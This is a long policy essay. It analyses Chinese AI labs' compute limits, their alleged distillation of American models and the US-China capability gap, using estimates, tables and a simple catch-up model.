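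Labs can still train models on Chinese chips. Meituan says it trained LongCat on more than 50,000 domestic chips without having to go back to an earlier saved version. Cunningham finds this technically plausible and estimates that the run took about 33 days. LongCat performs well below frontier models, however. A run the size of Kimi K3's would take roughly 49 days (range 33 to 146) on 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips, compared with about five days on the same number of GB300s.

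Huawei's chips are more competitive at running models for users, because speed there depends more on memory than on arithmetic. For this work, one GB300 matches only about three Ascends. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham calculates that these could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran the smaller V4 model, and estimates demand for DeepSeek's paid services at 3 to 10 trillion. The chips could plausibly meet all of that demand, though this is an estimate of their capacity, not their actual traffic. Serving users on Huawei chips leaves more time on Nvidia chips for training.

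Open-weight releases reduce this burden further, because other companies can serve the models on their own chips.

Cunningham estimates that the final training run may account for a fifth or less of what a lab spends on developing a model. The rest goes to testing designs and data, training small trial versions and refining the model after pre-training. Many of these jobs can run on smaller groups of chips, including chips made by Huawei's Chinese competitors.

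Extra work would probably take computing power from experiments first, because cutting service to users would lose the lab money and customers, and taking chips from a final training run would delay its next model. Lin Junyang, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that Chinese labs already had limited computing power and used most of it for current projects, while companies like OpenAI had plenty for exploring new designs (Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*).

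Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 50 to serve users, 10 for a final training run and 40 for experiments. If it takes up a project that Western researchers refused, and the project needs 10 units, the lab can keep serving users and complete the final run only by cutting its other experiments to 30 units. Its own plans would then progress more slowly, so counting the refused project alone would overstate how much extra AI research China does.

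An unfamiliar project would need even more compute for experiments, because nobody yet knows which approach works. Copying a finished American model takes less compute, since the result shows which approach to try. A narrow project that starts from an existing model takes even less, as R1-Zero's small share of compute suggests. A chip shortage would therefore do little to stop a Chinese lab from training an existing model to be better at, say, breaking into computer networks.

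China's government could also decide which projects get chips first. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 to 100,000 of Huawei's newest chips, available for most of a year, could support a program the size of Kimi K3's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 of the Ascend 950DT, the version with faster memory, in 2026. That would be enough for three to six such programs if none of the chips were used to serve users. So China could supply one more large project if officials made it a priority, but other companies would have to wait for their chips.

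### Are people or chips scarcer?

The best argument that skilled people are scarcer than chips is that they can make up for missing chips. Meta had many more chips than DeepSeek and used 11 times as many GPU-hours to train a model no better than DeepSeek's V3. Chips of the same model are also interchangeable, and a lab with money can often rent or smuggle them. Very few people have led a frontier training run, and they are much harder to replace.

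The people who run Chinese labs say they are short of chips. In the transcript of the investor meeting, which leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang, says that only a lack of compute keeps China's top labs from catching up (Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China's compute bottleneck* (2026)). DeepSeek doesn't appear to have confirmed the text, and Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, call the comments "widely attributed" to him. Liang was also raising money for chips, which gave him a reason to say his company lacked them. But he had said much the same in 2024, before DeepSeek took outside investment. American labs also complain about a lack of compute, so the complaint alone doesn't show that Chinese labs are unusually short of it.

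Moonshot's forecast is better evidence because only the chips would change. With the same staff and know-how, the company expects to need at least twice as long between releases. No comparable report describes a Chinese lab leaving chips idle because it can't find researchers. China already has more than 10,000 NeurIPS authors by the estimate above, while its leading chipmaker produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

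For general capability research, Chinese labs are very probably shorter of chips than of researchers. If 15 or even 150 researchers left America for Chinese labs, most of them would have to wait for compute, although the few who know how to avoid wasted experiments would reduce the amount needed. For a narrow project that builds on an existing model, the right people may be harder to find than the chips.

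A large enough refusal could ease China's chip shortage. If American labs stopped general capability research, they would need fewer chips, and Nvidia would want other customers. One condition for selling H200s to China is a certification that enough are available in the United States. That condition would be easier to meet if American demand fell. Chinese labs would still need the US government's permission to buy the chips.

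## How much do Chinese models owe to distillation from American ones?

A lab that is short of chips can train a model with fewer of them by distilling another company's model. In distillation, a developer sends prompts to a strong model and trains its own model on the responses. American officials say that Chinese labs depend on distilling American models. The Chinese government calls the practice normal, and Moonshot, a Chinese lab, denies having done it. If Western researchers refused to do some work, Chinese labs would be slowed down too, to the extent that they depend on American models.

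### What a student can learn from a teacher

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and picking one. To train a student on a teacher's answer, the developer goes through the answer token by token, looks up the probability the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote, and adjusts the student's weights to raise it. Training reduces this quantity:

loss = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)

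Here *p*₁ is the student's probability for the first token of the answer, *p*₂ for the second, and so on, each given the prompt and the preceding tokens. Pre-training on ordinary web pages uses the same calculation, but in distillation a stronger model wrote the text and the developer chose the questions.

Distillation originally trained a student model on a teacher model's probabilities, not just its text. Quanta Magazine traces the method to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and two other Google researchers, who wanted to replace a cumbersome group of models with a single one. They noticed that training usually treated all wrong answers as equally bad, whereas a teacher's probabilities show which ones are nearly right. Suppose a sentence begins "She poured milk into her", and the teacher gives "coffee" 60%, "tea" 30% and "shoe" almost nothing. From these probabilities a student can learn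 that "tea" would also have been fine, whereas the finished text shows only that the next word was "coffee".

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a February 2026 post by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, explains that companies selling access to their models don't reveal enough of these probabilities for this form of distillation. A customer could estimate them by repeating a prompt, but measuring the 30% for "tea" with a typical error of three percentage points would take about 230 repeats, and that covers only one word. Anyone can read all the probabilities directly from an open-weight model, so a Chinese lab can learn more from each sentence written by another Chinese lab's open model than from one written by Claude.

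What people now call distillation is mostly a way to make synthetic training data, as Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that developers also use strong models to clean their data and to grade their own models' work. A program could check the answers in R1's training, but no simple program can judge whether a model has converted a large codebase into another programming language without breaking anything. A strong model can try to judge this, acting as a teacher that supplies only the reward while the student model learns from its own attempts. The teacher can also write the tasks that the student practices on.

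Developers especially want the teacher model's reasoning, the steps it writes out before its final answer, so many American companies hide it. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, natolambert argues that answers are very hard to train on without the reasoning.

### The test in the R1 paper

DeepSeek published a direct comparison of distillation and reinforcement learning, using two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. It trained one copy on about 800,000 examples it had prepared with its R1 model, and the other by reinforcement learning on that copy's own attempts for more than 10,000 steps. The distilled copy scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and the other scored 47.0%.

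Smaller students also did well. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists AIME scores of 69.7% for a student with 14 billion parameters, 55.5% for one with 7 billion, and 28.9% for one with 1.5 billion, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. The 7-billion-parameter student beat a model more than four times its size that had no teacher.

But reinforcement learning worked much better on V3, a much larger model. The result, R1-Zero, scored 77.9% without a teacher, higher than any of these students. A lab with a strong enough base model can reach that level without distillation, though it needs more compute.

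The comparison also leaves out the cost of the teacher model, R1, which DeepSeek had to build before anyone could distill from it. The R1 paper calls distillation economical and effective, but adds that going beyond the present limits of AI may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

A distilled model can still overtake the model it learned from if its developer keeps training it. Lambert writes in Interconnects that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, even though much of Sonnet's strength came from distilling Opus. A White House memo in April 2026 said that covertly distilled models don't match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.AI's GLM 5.1.

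### What American companies and officials allege

The accusations go back to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid service, according to Just Security. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* gave the first detailed numbers. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but it said three Chinese labs had accessed Claude through resellers and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, attributing over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

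MiniMax and Moonshot mostly tried to copy Claude's skill at coding and using software tools. DeepSeek asked Claude to reason step by step, to assign grades, and to write versions of politically sensitive answers that would satisfy Chinese censors. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is good evidence that at least one Chinese lab wants to distill from the newest American model, though it doesn't show how much MiniMax's own model improved.

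*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a June letter in which Anthropic told American lawmakers that people affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges with its models in about six weeks. The letter called this the largest known distillation campaign.

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 the following month, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then one of Anthropic's newest models, to develop K3. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* explains that the administration defended ordinary distillation, which developers use to make small, cheap models, but treated large covert campaigns as theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

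The broadest accusation came in September, when three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They wrote that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy and had significantly shortened their development times.

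Part of the case against DeepSeek can't be right as written. The agencies list Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1, but DeepSeek had released both by January 2025, before any of those models came out. DeepSeek updated V3 and R1 during 2025, and the agencies may mean the updates. But they also list Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025, after the period from late 2024 to mid-2025 when they say the distillation took place. These errors are a reason for caution about the agencies' larger claim, though they don't clear DeepSeek.

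On September 30, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling its models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, reports 16,000 requests from 4,000 accounts, all aimed at the models' hidden reasoning. This is far smaller than the totals Anthropic reported.

Other evidence comes from the Chinese models themselves. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* cites an academic study in which Alibaba's Qwen-Max, Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus and DeepSeek's V3 ranked at or near the top for signs of distillation. It also cites Bessent's claim that the government had found American watermarks in many Chinese models. These traces suggest that the Chinese models were trained on American models' output, but some of that output could have come from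 chatbot text on the public web. The traces also don't show how much the output helped.

CNAS infers that Chinese companies benefit greatly from distillation because they spend so much on it, and capable firms in a fiercely competitive market would be making a remarkable mistake if it didn't help them. But according to Uren, Chinese customers can buy resold access to Claude for as much as 70% to 90% below the official price. At that price, even a modest improvement would be worth buying.

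### What the accused and the skeptics reply

Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with other companies, denied the accusation over K3 on Chinese state media. Liu's *What is China's Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled* reports that most analysts also found it unlikely. Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research said Moonshot would not have had enough time, because the latest American models had only limited availability before K3's launch. Researchers in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026) pointed to a lack of evidence and to K3's own technical innovations. Lambert agrees that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, though it could help later models.

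This is a good defense against the claim about Fable, though the security agencies repeated that claim in September. It doesn't address Anthropic's February accusation, which concerned older Claude models. Moonshot would have had months to use what it collected from those. Anthropic said it had matched details of the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Moonshot may therefore have learned a good deal from the older models even if it learned nothing from Fable.

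China's Ministry of Commerce called the September charges groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry also threatened to retaliate if the US acted against Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li (2026) in the state-run Global Times (*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Beijing had already accused American firms of training on Chinese models (Deccan Chronicle, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026).

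American companies benefit from Chinese models too. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) gives the example of Cursor, a coding tool whose American maker built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and admitted this only after developers found Kimi's name in the software. Moonshot had published Kimi's weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic forbids the distillation it accuses Moonshot of. That difference matters to the charge of theft, but not to the question of who learns from whom.

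The Fudan commentary also points out that a teacher model's answers don't reveal how it was designed. DeepSeek could not have worked out from Claude's text how to shrink its KV cache or balance its experts. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly told a House committee that the distillation campaigns were serious and that the US should prevent them, but that they "do not fully explain" China's progress (Chan, 2026). Distillation can improve a model only so far, and Chinese labs have published work that American researchers recognize as original.

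American labs stand to gain from the distillation charge. Chinese labs undercut them on price, and if Chinese progress is mostly copied, it is no longer evidence that chip export controls have failed. Anthropic, which has long supported those controls, made this argument in its February post. The public response was skeptical. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that critics brought up Anthropic's own use of other people's work. Anthropic had paid authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over that use.

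Hypocrisy wouldn't make the accusation false, though, and some skeptics have interests of their own. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), which argues that people overstate the effect of distillation, comes from a researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that also distills other firms' models. Anthropic's counts of exchanges are fairly credible because it can see its own traffic, but it is much less able to tell how much those exchanges helped a Chinese model.

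### Sixteen million exchanges next to V3's training data

As a rough estimate, if each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion in V3's pre-training data. The table uses the same assumption for each lab and compares the totals with the 6.4 billion tokens of examples that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1.

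| Lab | Exchanges Anthropic alleges | Tokens, at 2,000 per exchange | Share of V3's pre-training data | Multiple of R1's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 0.002% | 0.05 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 26 billion | 0.2% | 4 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 58 billion | 0.4% | 9 |

The figure of 2,000 tokens per exchange is a guess. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000, because coding sessions are long, and estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together. That would still be only 1% to 3% of V3's pre-training data. The true amount could be higher, since Anthropic counted only the exchanges it detected and the labs also used other American models. But less of it may be useful, because each exchange in a long session may repeat much of the one before.

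On either assumption, DeepSeek got little from Claude in this campaign. Even at 25,000 tokens per exchange, it would have collected under 4 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning data. Lambert calls the likely effect on its next model negligible. CNAS reaches a more alarming result. It divides Lambert's total among the three labs and says each share exceeds R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". But an equal share would be about 8 to 21 times as large, and DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges.

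MiniMax's and Alibaba's totals, however, look large compared with the data labs use after pre-training, though tiny compared with pre-training data. Lambert's institute used 20 billion tokens of examples to fine-tune its Olmo 3 model, and he thinks ten times as much would be reasonable.

### Why a little text can matter late in training

Pre-training gives a model broad knowledge from text of uneven quality. The later stages teach it to use that knowledge, for example to plan a long task, check its own work and recover from errors. These stages can be short, and the ones that made DeepSeek's V3 a useful assistant took about 0.2% of its GPU-hours. A few billion well-chosen tokens can therefore change a model's behavior much more than the same number of tokens from ordinary web pages.

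Examples from a teacher also help reinforcement learning get started. R1, for example, learned nothing from a question if it got all 16 answers wrong. Suppose a model solves a new kind of problem once in 1,000 tries. The chance that at least one of 16 answers is right is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%, so nearly all the compute is wasted. If a teacher's worked examples raise the success rate to one in ten, that chance rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%.

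A teacher mainly saves compute and money. The lab could manage without one by letting its model keep trying and then training it on the rare successes, which *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* recommends as a fallback. But each success would take 1,000 attempts on average instead of ten. The lab could also pay human experts to write the examples, as American labs do, though that is slow and expensive.

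After that, the student has to learn from its own attempts, which a teacher's text can't replace. Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final ability. He also notes that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, and that training on another model's output sometimes makes the student worse. Distillation probably helps most when a lab enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics.

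Nobody outside the labs can measure the total benefit. According to CNAS, measuring it would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. From a few public examples, Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a lab reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, but not ten times less. One example, Olmo 3, beat comparable open models with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only part of the reason.

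Training compute grows about 4.1-fold a year, so a tenfold disadvantage means a delay of about 20 months. If distillation cut the compute a lab needed to a third, it would save about nine of those months. If it cut the compute to a sixth, it would save about 15 and leave a delay of five, which is close to the actual gap. These estimates are probably too high, because American labs also train new models on the output of their own older ones. Chinese labs also have other ways to catch up, such as the efficient designs they publish. Distillation could plausibly account for several months of their progress, but the security agencies' claim that it is the core of the labs' strategy goes beyond the public evidence.

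Better American defenses against distillation have already helped delay one Chinese model, Z.AI's GLM-5.5.

### What is left to distill after a refusal

A Chinese lab can distill only a model that exists and it can access. If Western researchers refuse to develop some capability, no Western model can write examples of it or grade attempts at it. A Chinese lab that wanted the capability would have to hire human experts or train through many failed attempts. In the example above, the second option took 100 times as many attempts per success at the start.

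If Western researchers do the work and their employer sells the result, a Chinese lab can start learning from it almost at once, as MiniMax did within 24 hours. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the protections that American labs build in against uses such as bioweapons. A model that refuses questions about pathogens gives the Chinese lab no answers to copy, but its general skill in biology or coding can still pass to a model without those protections. If a dangerous capability depends on that general skill, doing the work in the West could therefore lead to a Chinese version sooner.

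To deprive Chinese labs of good teacher models, the refusal would have to cover every lab able to build one. If Anthropic's staff refused and OpenAI released a similar model, Chinese labs would switch to that one. A refusal also wouldn't remove the models already on sale, which Chinese labs could keep learning from until they caught up, or Chinese open-weight models, which any lab in China can use as teachers.

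Losing access to American models would hurt some Chinese labs more than others. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, a blog post whose author had visited most of the leading Chinese labs, argues that independent companies such as Moonshot and MiniMax distill because they lack good data, while labs inside large companies can draw on data from their own users. Anthropic later accused Alibaba, one of those large companies, of distillation, which weakens the contrast. The author also reports that a Chinese team tried local data suppliers and found the quality poor. But he thinks a better data industry would be easy to build, and he expects the loss of American models to set the labs back only temporarily.

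Staff could also refuse to help release a model rather than refuse to develop it. When the US government briefly put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, Uren thought this had probably stopped Chinese labs from distilling them, but only because hardly anyone else could use them either. A refusal to release would work the same way. The company would lose sales and the public would go without the model, but the American lead would grow, because the lab could keep advancing in private while Chinese labs could not distill its newest model.

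## If the American frontier slowed, would Chinese labs slow too?

Chinese labs learn from American ones in other ways besides distillation. If American labs slowed, Chinese labs would gradually run out of things to learn from them and would have to rely more on their own research. The timing would depend on how far behind Chinese labs are now, and estimates of the gap range from a few weeks to nine months.

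### How far behind Chinese models are

The usual way to measure the gap is to ask when the best American model was about as good as the best Chinese model is today. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Between 2023 and late 2025, every model at the top of the index was American, and Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The longest gap came in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4, which was then 14 months old.

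In a later study, Epoch AI compared closed models with open-weight ones, the best of which are mostly Chinese. From January to May 2026, the open models were four months behind on average. Epoch AI's earlier study of open-weight models had found a gap of three months, so by this measure the gap had grown slightly rather than shrunk from seven months. The method is lenient, because it counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the gap is six months.

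CAISI (2026), the US government's testing center for AI, found a longer gap. In its April evaluation, DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4-Pro looked only two months behind.

Others express the gap as a percentage, which makes it look small. Stanford's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, put it at 2.7% in March 2026, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence analysts estimated that it fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). By October it was about 3%, according to the state-run newspaper China Daily (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

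Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on July 16, 2026, persuaded some people that China had closed the gap with the US. It came third on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that users of the comparison site Arena ranked its text answers above those of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

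In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on Artificial Analysis' index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's, using preliminary results. *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* adds that K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index lies exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, so by that measure K3 was about what should have been expected from China in July.

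In October Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). It scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and the newest flagships from Google and OpenAI, all at 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). By December 4, after new American releases, it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points (EconoTimes, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*). In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that chip controls and the crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

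Points on this index aren't comparable over long periods. Artificial Analysis scored K3 at 57 in July (*Kimi K3*, 2026) but later listed the same model at 44, apparently because it had moved to a harder version of the index (*Kimi K3 (Max)*). In April, the best open-weight models were six points behind GPT-5.5 (Artificial Analysis, *Recent open weights model launches*, 2026). The 11 or 12 points in December therefore don't show that the gap doubled.

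### Why the measures disagree

The AI Index's 2.7% comes from votes on Arena, where users see two anonymous answers and pick the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If one model is rated *D* points above another, it should win this share of their contests:

share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points on Arena and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 had about 40 fewer, so users would prefer Claude's answer about 56% of the time. The 2.7% gap in points means very little, because it would fall to 1.6% if Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, even with the same votes.

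Users also mostly ask questions that many models can answer well, so their votes provide little evidence about performance on the hardest tasks. The table compares K3 with the strongest American models. The first and third rows come from The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, the second from Artificial Analysis, and the last two from a joint British and American test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

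| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|
| User votes on code for web pages (rating) | 1,679 | 1,631 |
| Private test of office work (rating) | 1,543 | 1,574 |
| Hardest expert mathematics (share solved) | about 39% | close to 90% |
| Attack on a simulated company network (average steps out of 32) | 17 | 28.5 |
| Software flaws turned into full control of the target (out of 41) | 0 | 20 |

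K3 leads or nearly leads at ordinary work for customers but is far behind on the hardest mathematics and hacking. A researcher who refuses to work on a dangerous capability will usually care more about those last two.

Chinese labs may also train specifically for public tests. CAISI found that V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 each scored 96% on one mathematics contest, but on a private test of converting programs from one language to another, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a think tank, compared distilled models to pupils who learn to pass tests without fully understanding the subject (DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026)). Training for public tests can't fully explain K3's performance, though, because K3 came second on Artificial Analysis' office-work test, where the tasks are secret.

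The size of the lag also depends on whether we count back to the release of the models that followers now match, or forward to when they will match the newest one. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. But American models had made an unusually large jump in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and the open models had not reached that level. scaling01 projected that Moonshot and Z.AI would need almost nine months to match Mythos Preview. If the leader has just sped up, a follower can be five months behind by the first measure and nine by the second.

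By October, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash ranked second on Artificial Analysis' cybersecurity index, with a 57% success rate (박, 2026, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*). Some of the catching up may be real, but the public versions of American models have safeguards that can make them refuse hacking tasks, which may have lowered their scores. The British and American testers had turned those safeguards off.

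Finally, people outside the labs can measure only the models they know about. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before the company announced it. Unreleased models make the true American lead longer than the measured one, and Chinese labs can't learn from those models' answers.

A gap of seven months is a reasonable starting point for a calculation. It falls within the range of the more careful estimates, though the gap is much shorter for some everyday uses.

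### What followers learn from leaders

The easiest thing for Chinese labs to learn from American ones is that an idea works. A lab with few chips can't test every promising idea, and a successful American release shows which one is worth testing, even if the company explains nothing. Papers help more, though the leading American labs publish few details of their best models. Chinese labs also benefit from the models' answers, from people who have worked at American labs, and from shared tools. Chinese researchers write much of their software with PyTorch, a free toolkit that Meta's researchers created.

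These benefits would fade at different speeds after a refusal. The supply of proof would stop as soon as American labs stopped showing new results. Existing American models would remain useful for training Chinese ones until the Chinese models matched them. A former employee's knowledge would go out of date more slowly than usual, because the frontier would be moving more slowly. Old papers, free software and the open-weight models that Chinese labs use to learn from each other would stay available for good.

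### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on September 12, 2024, and published charts showing that the model did better on hard problems the longer OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning and the longer it reasoned before answering. OpenAI did not publish the training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users.

Within 11 weeks, two Chinese labs had released previews of their own reasoning models, DeepSeek's R1 on November 20 and Alibaba's QwQ on November 28. DeepSeek published the full R1 on January 20, 2025, with its weights and a paper explaining the method, and Moonshot presented a similar model, Kimi k1.5, the same week. R1 solved 79.8% of problems on the AIME mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for the December version of o1. On Arena in February, R1 was 0.4% behind o1.

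It probably wasn't a coincidence that three Chinese labs produced such similar models in four months. The release of o1 evidently persuaded them to devote their chips to models like it.

But DeepSeek already had a crucial part of the method. In February 2024, seven months before o1, it published a paper on mathematical reasoning that introduced the technique of scoring each answer against a group of others. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, wrote after R1's release that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. DeepSeek might well have built a reasoning model without o1, though probably later, and nobody knows whether the delay would have been three months or two years.

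The four months also understate OpenAI's head start. In November 2023, Reuters reported on an internal OpenAI project called Q*, which could solve simple mathematics problems. Later reports linked it to o1. If the work on o1 began with Q*, DeepSeek finished about 14 months after OpenAI had its first encouraging results. OpenAI showed outsiders nothing for most of that time, so they had little to copy.

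### Ideas that went from China to America

The most influential idea to come out of a lab in China is probably the residual connection, which Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft's Beijing lab published in 2015. Very deep neural networks had been hard to train because each layer had to pass on everything useful from the layer before. He's team let each layer calculate only a change, *F*(*x*), and add it to its input:

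output = *x* + *F*(*x*)

If a layer has nothing useful to add, *F*(*x*) can be close to zero. The team trained networks with 152 layers this way, and language models such as GPT and Claude use the same connection. But the work came from an American company's lab, so it is better evidence about researchers in China than about Chinese companies.

More recent examples come from Chinese companies. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, used DeepSeek's group scoring to train its Olmo models. For Olmo 3, it also adopted improvements that ByteDance and Tsinghua University had published in March 2025. With one of these, the training software discards questions the model can't learn from because its answers are all right or all wrong, and draws new questions until it has a full batch of useful ones.

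DeepSeek's work on 8-bit arithmetic influenced Nvidia, which added a similar method of scaling small groups of numbers to its own training software. Anyone who trains a model on Nvidia chips can now use that method.

Some ideas have gone back and forth between American and Chinese researchers. In 2024, the American researcher Keller Jordan and several colleagues developed a training method called Muon and tested it on small models. In early 2025, Moonshot showed how to make it work on much larger ones and reported that it needed about half as much computation as the standard method. Moonshot then used a modified version to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters.

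These examples show that Chinese labs can produce methods worth copying. It's unclear how much the leading American companies depend on those methods, because OpenAI and Anthropic rarely disclose how they train their models. Most of the known borrowers are organizations that publish their own work.

### A simple model of leader and follower

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose that American labs normally advance by one unit a month, so that a unit is one month of progress at the old speed. Chinese labs advance at this speed:

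Chinese speed = *r* + *kG*

Here *r* is how fast Chinese labs would progress with no American advances to learn from, *G* is how many months they are behind, and *k* is how much the gap speeds them up. They progress faster when they are further behind because they have more to learn.

For the gap to stay at seven months, both sides must advance by one unit a month. That requires *r* + 7*k* = 1, or:

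*k* = (1 − *r*) ÷ 7

If *r* is 0.3, 70% of Chinese labs' present speed comes from learning from American labs, compared with only 20% if *r* is 0.8.

If a refusal halves the Americans' speed, the gap moves toward (0.5 − *r*) ÷ *k*, the size at which Chinese labs also advance by half a unit a month. For *r* = 0.3, this is 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 2 months. For *r* = 0.5, it is zero, so the gap keeps shrinking but never disappears. For *r* = 0.8, Chinese labs advance faster than half a unit a month on their own, and they catch up after about 18 months.

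If the American labs stop completely, Chinese labs always catch up, in −7 × ln(*r*) ÷ (1 − *r*) months. After that, nobody is ahead of them, so they move the frontier at their own pace.

| Own pace, *r* | American lead after one year at half speed | Eventual lead at half speed | Months until China draws level if American labs stop | Progress of the frontier in two years if they stop (normally 24) |
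|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5 months | 2 months | 12 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 months | close to zero | 10 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 1.9 months | none after 18 months | 8 | 13 |

If the Americans stop completely, they therefore lose their lead within about a year in all three cases. The value of *r* matters much more after that. Every row will alarm someone who mainly fears Chinese leadership, but someone who fears the technology itself, whoever builds it, may care more about the last column, in which the world's most capable AI advances by only 15% to 54% of the normal amount over two years.

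A smaller gap shortens the times in proportion. If Chinese labs started four months behind instead of seven, they would catch up after about 7, 5.5 and 4.5 months.

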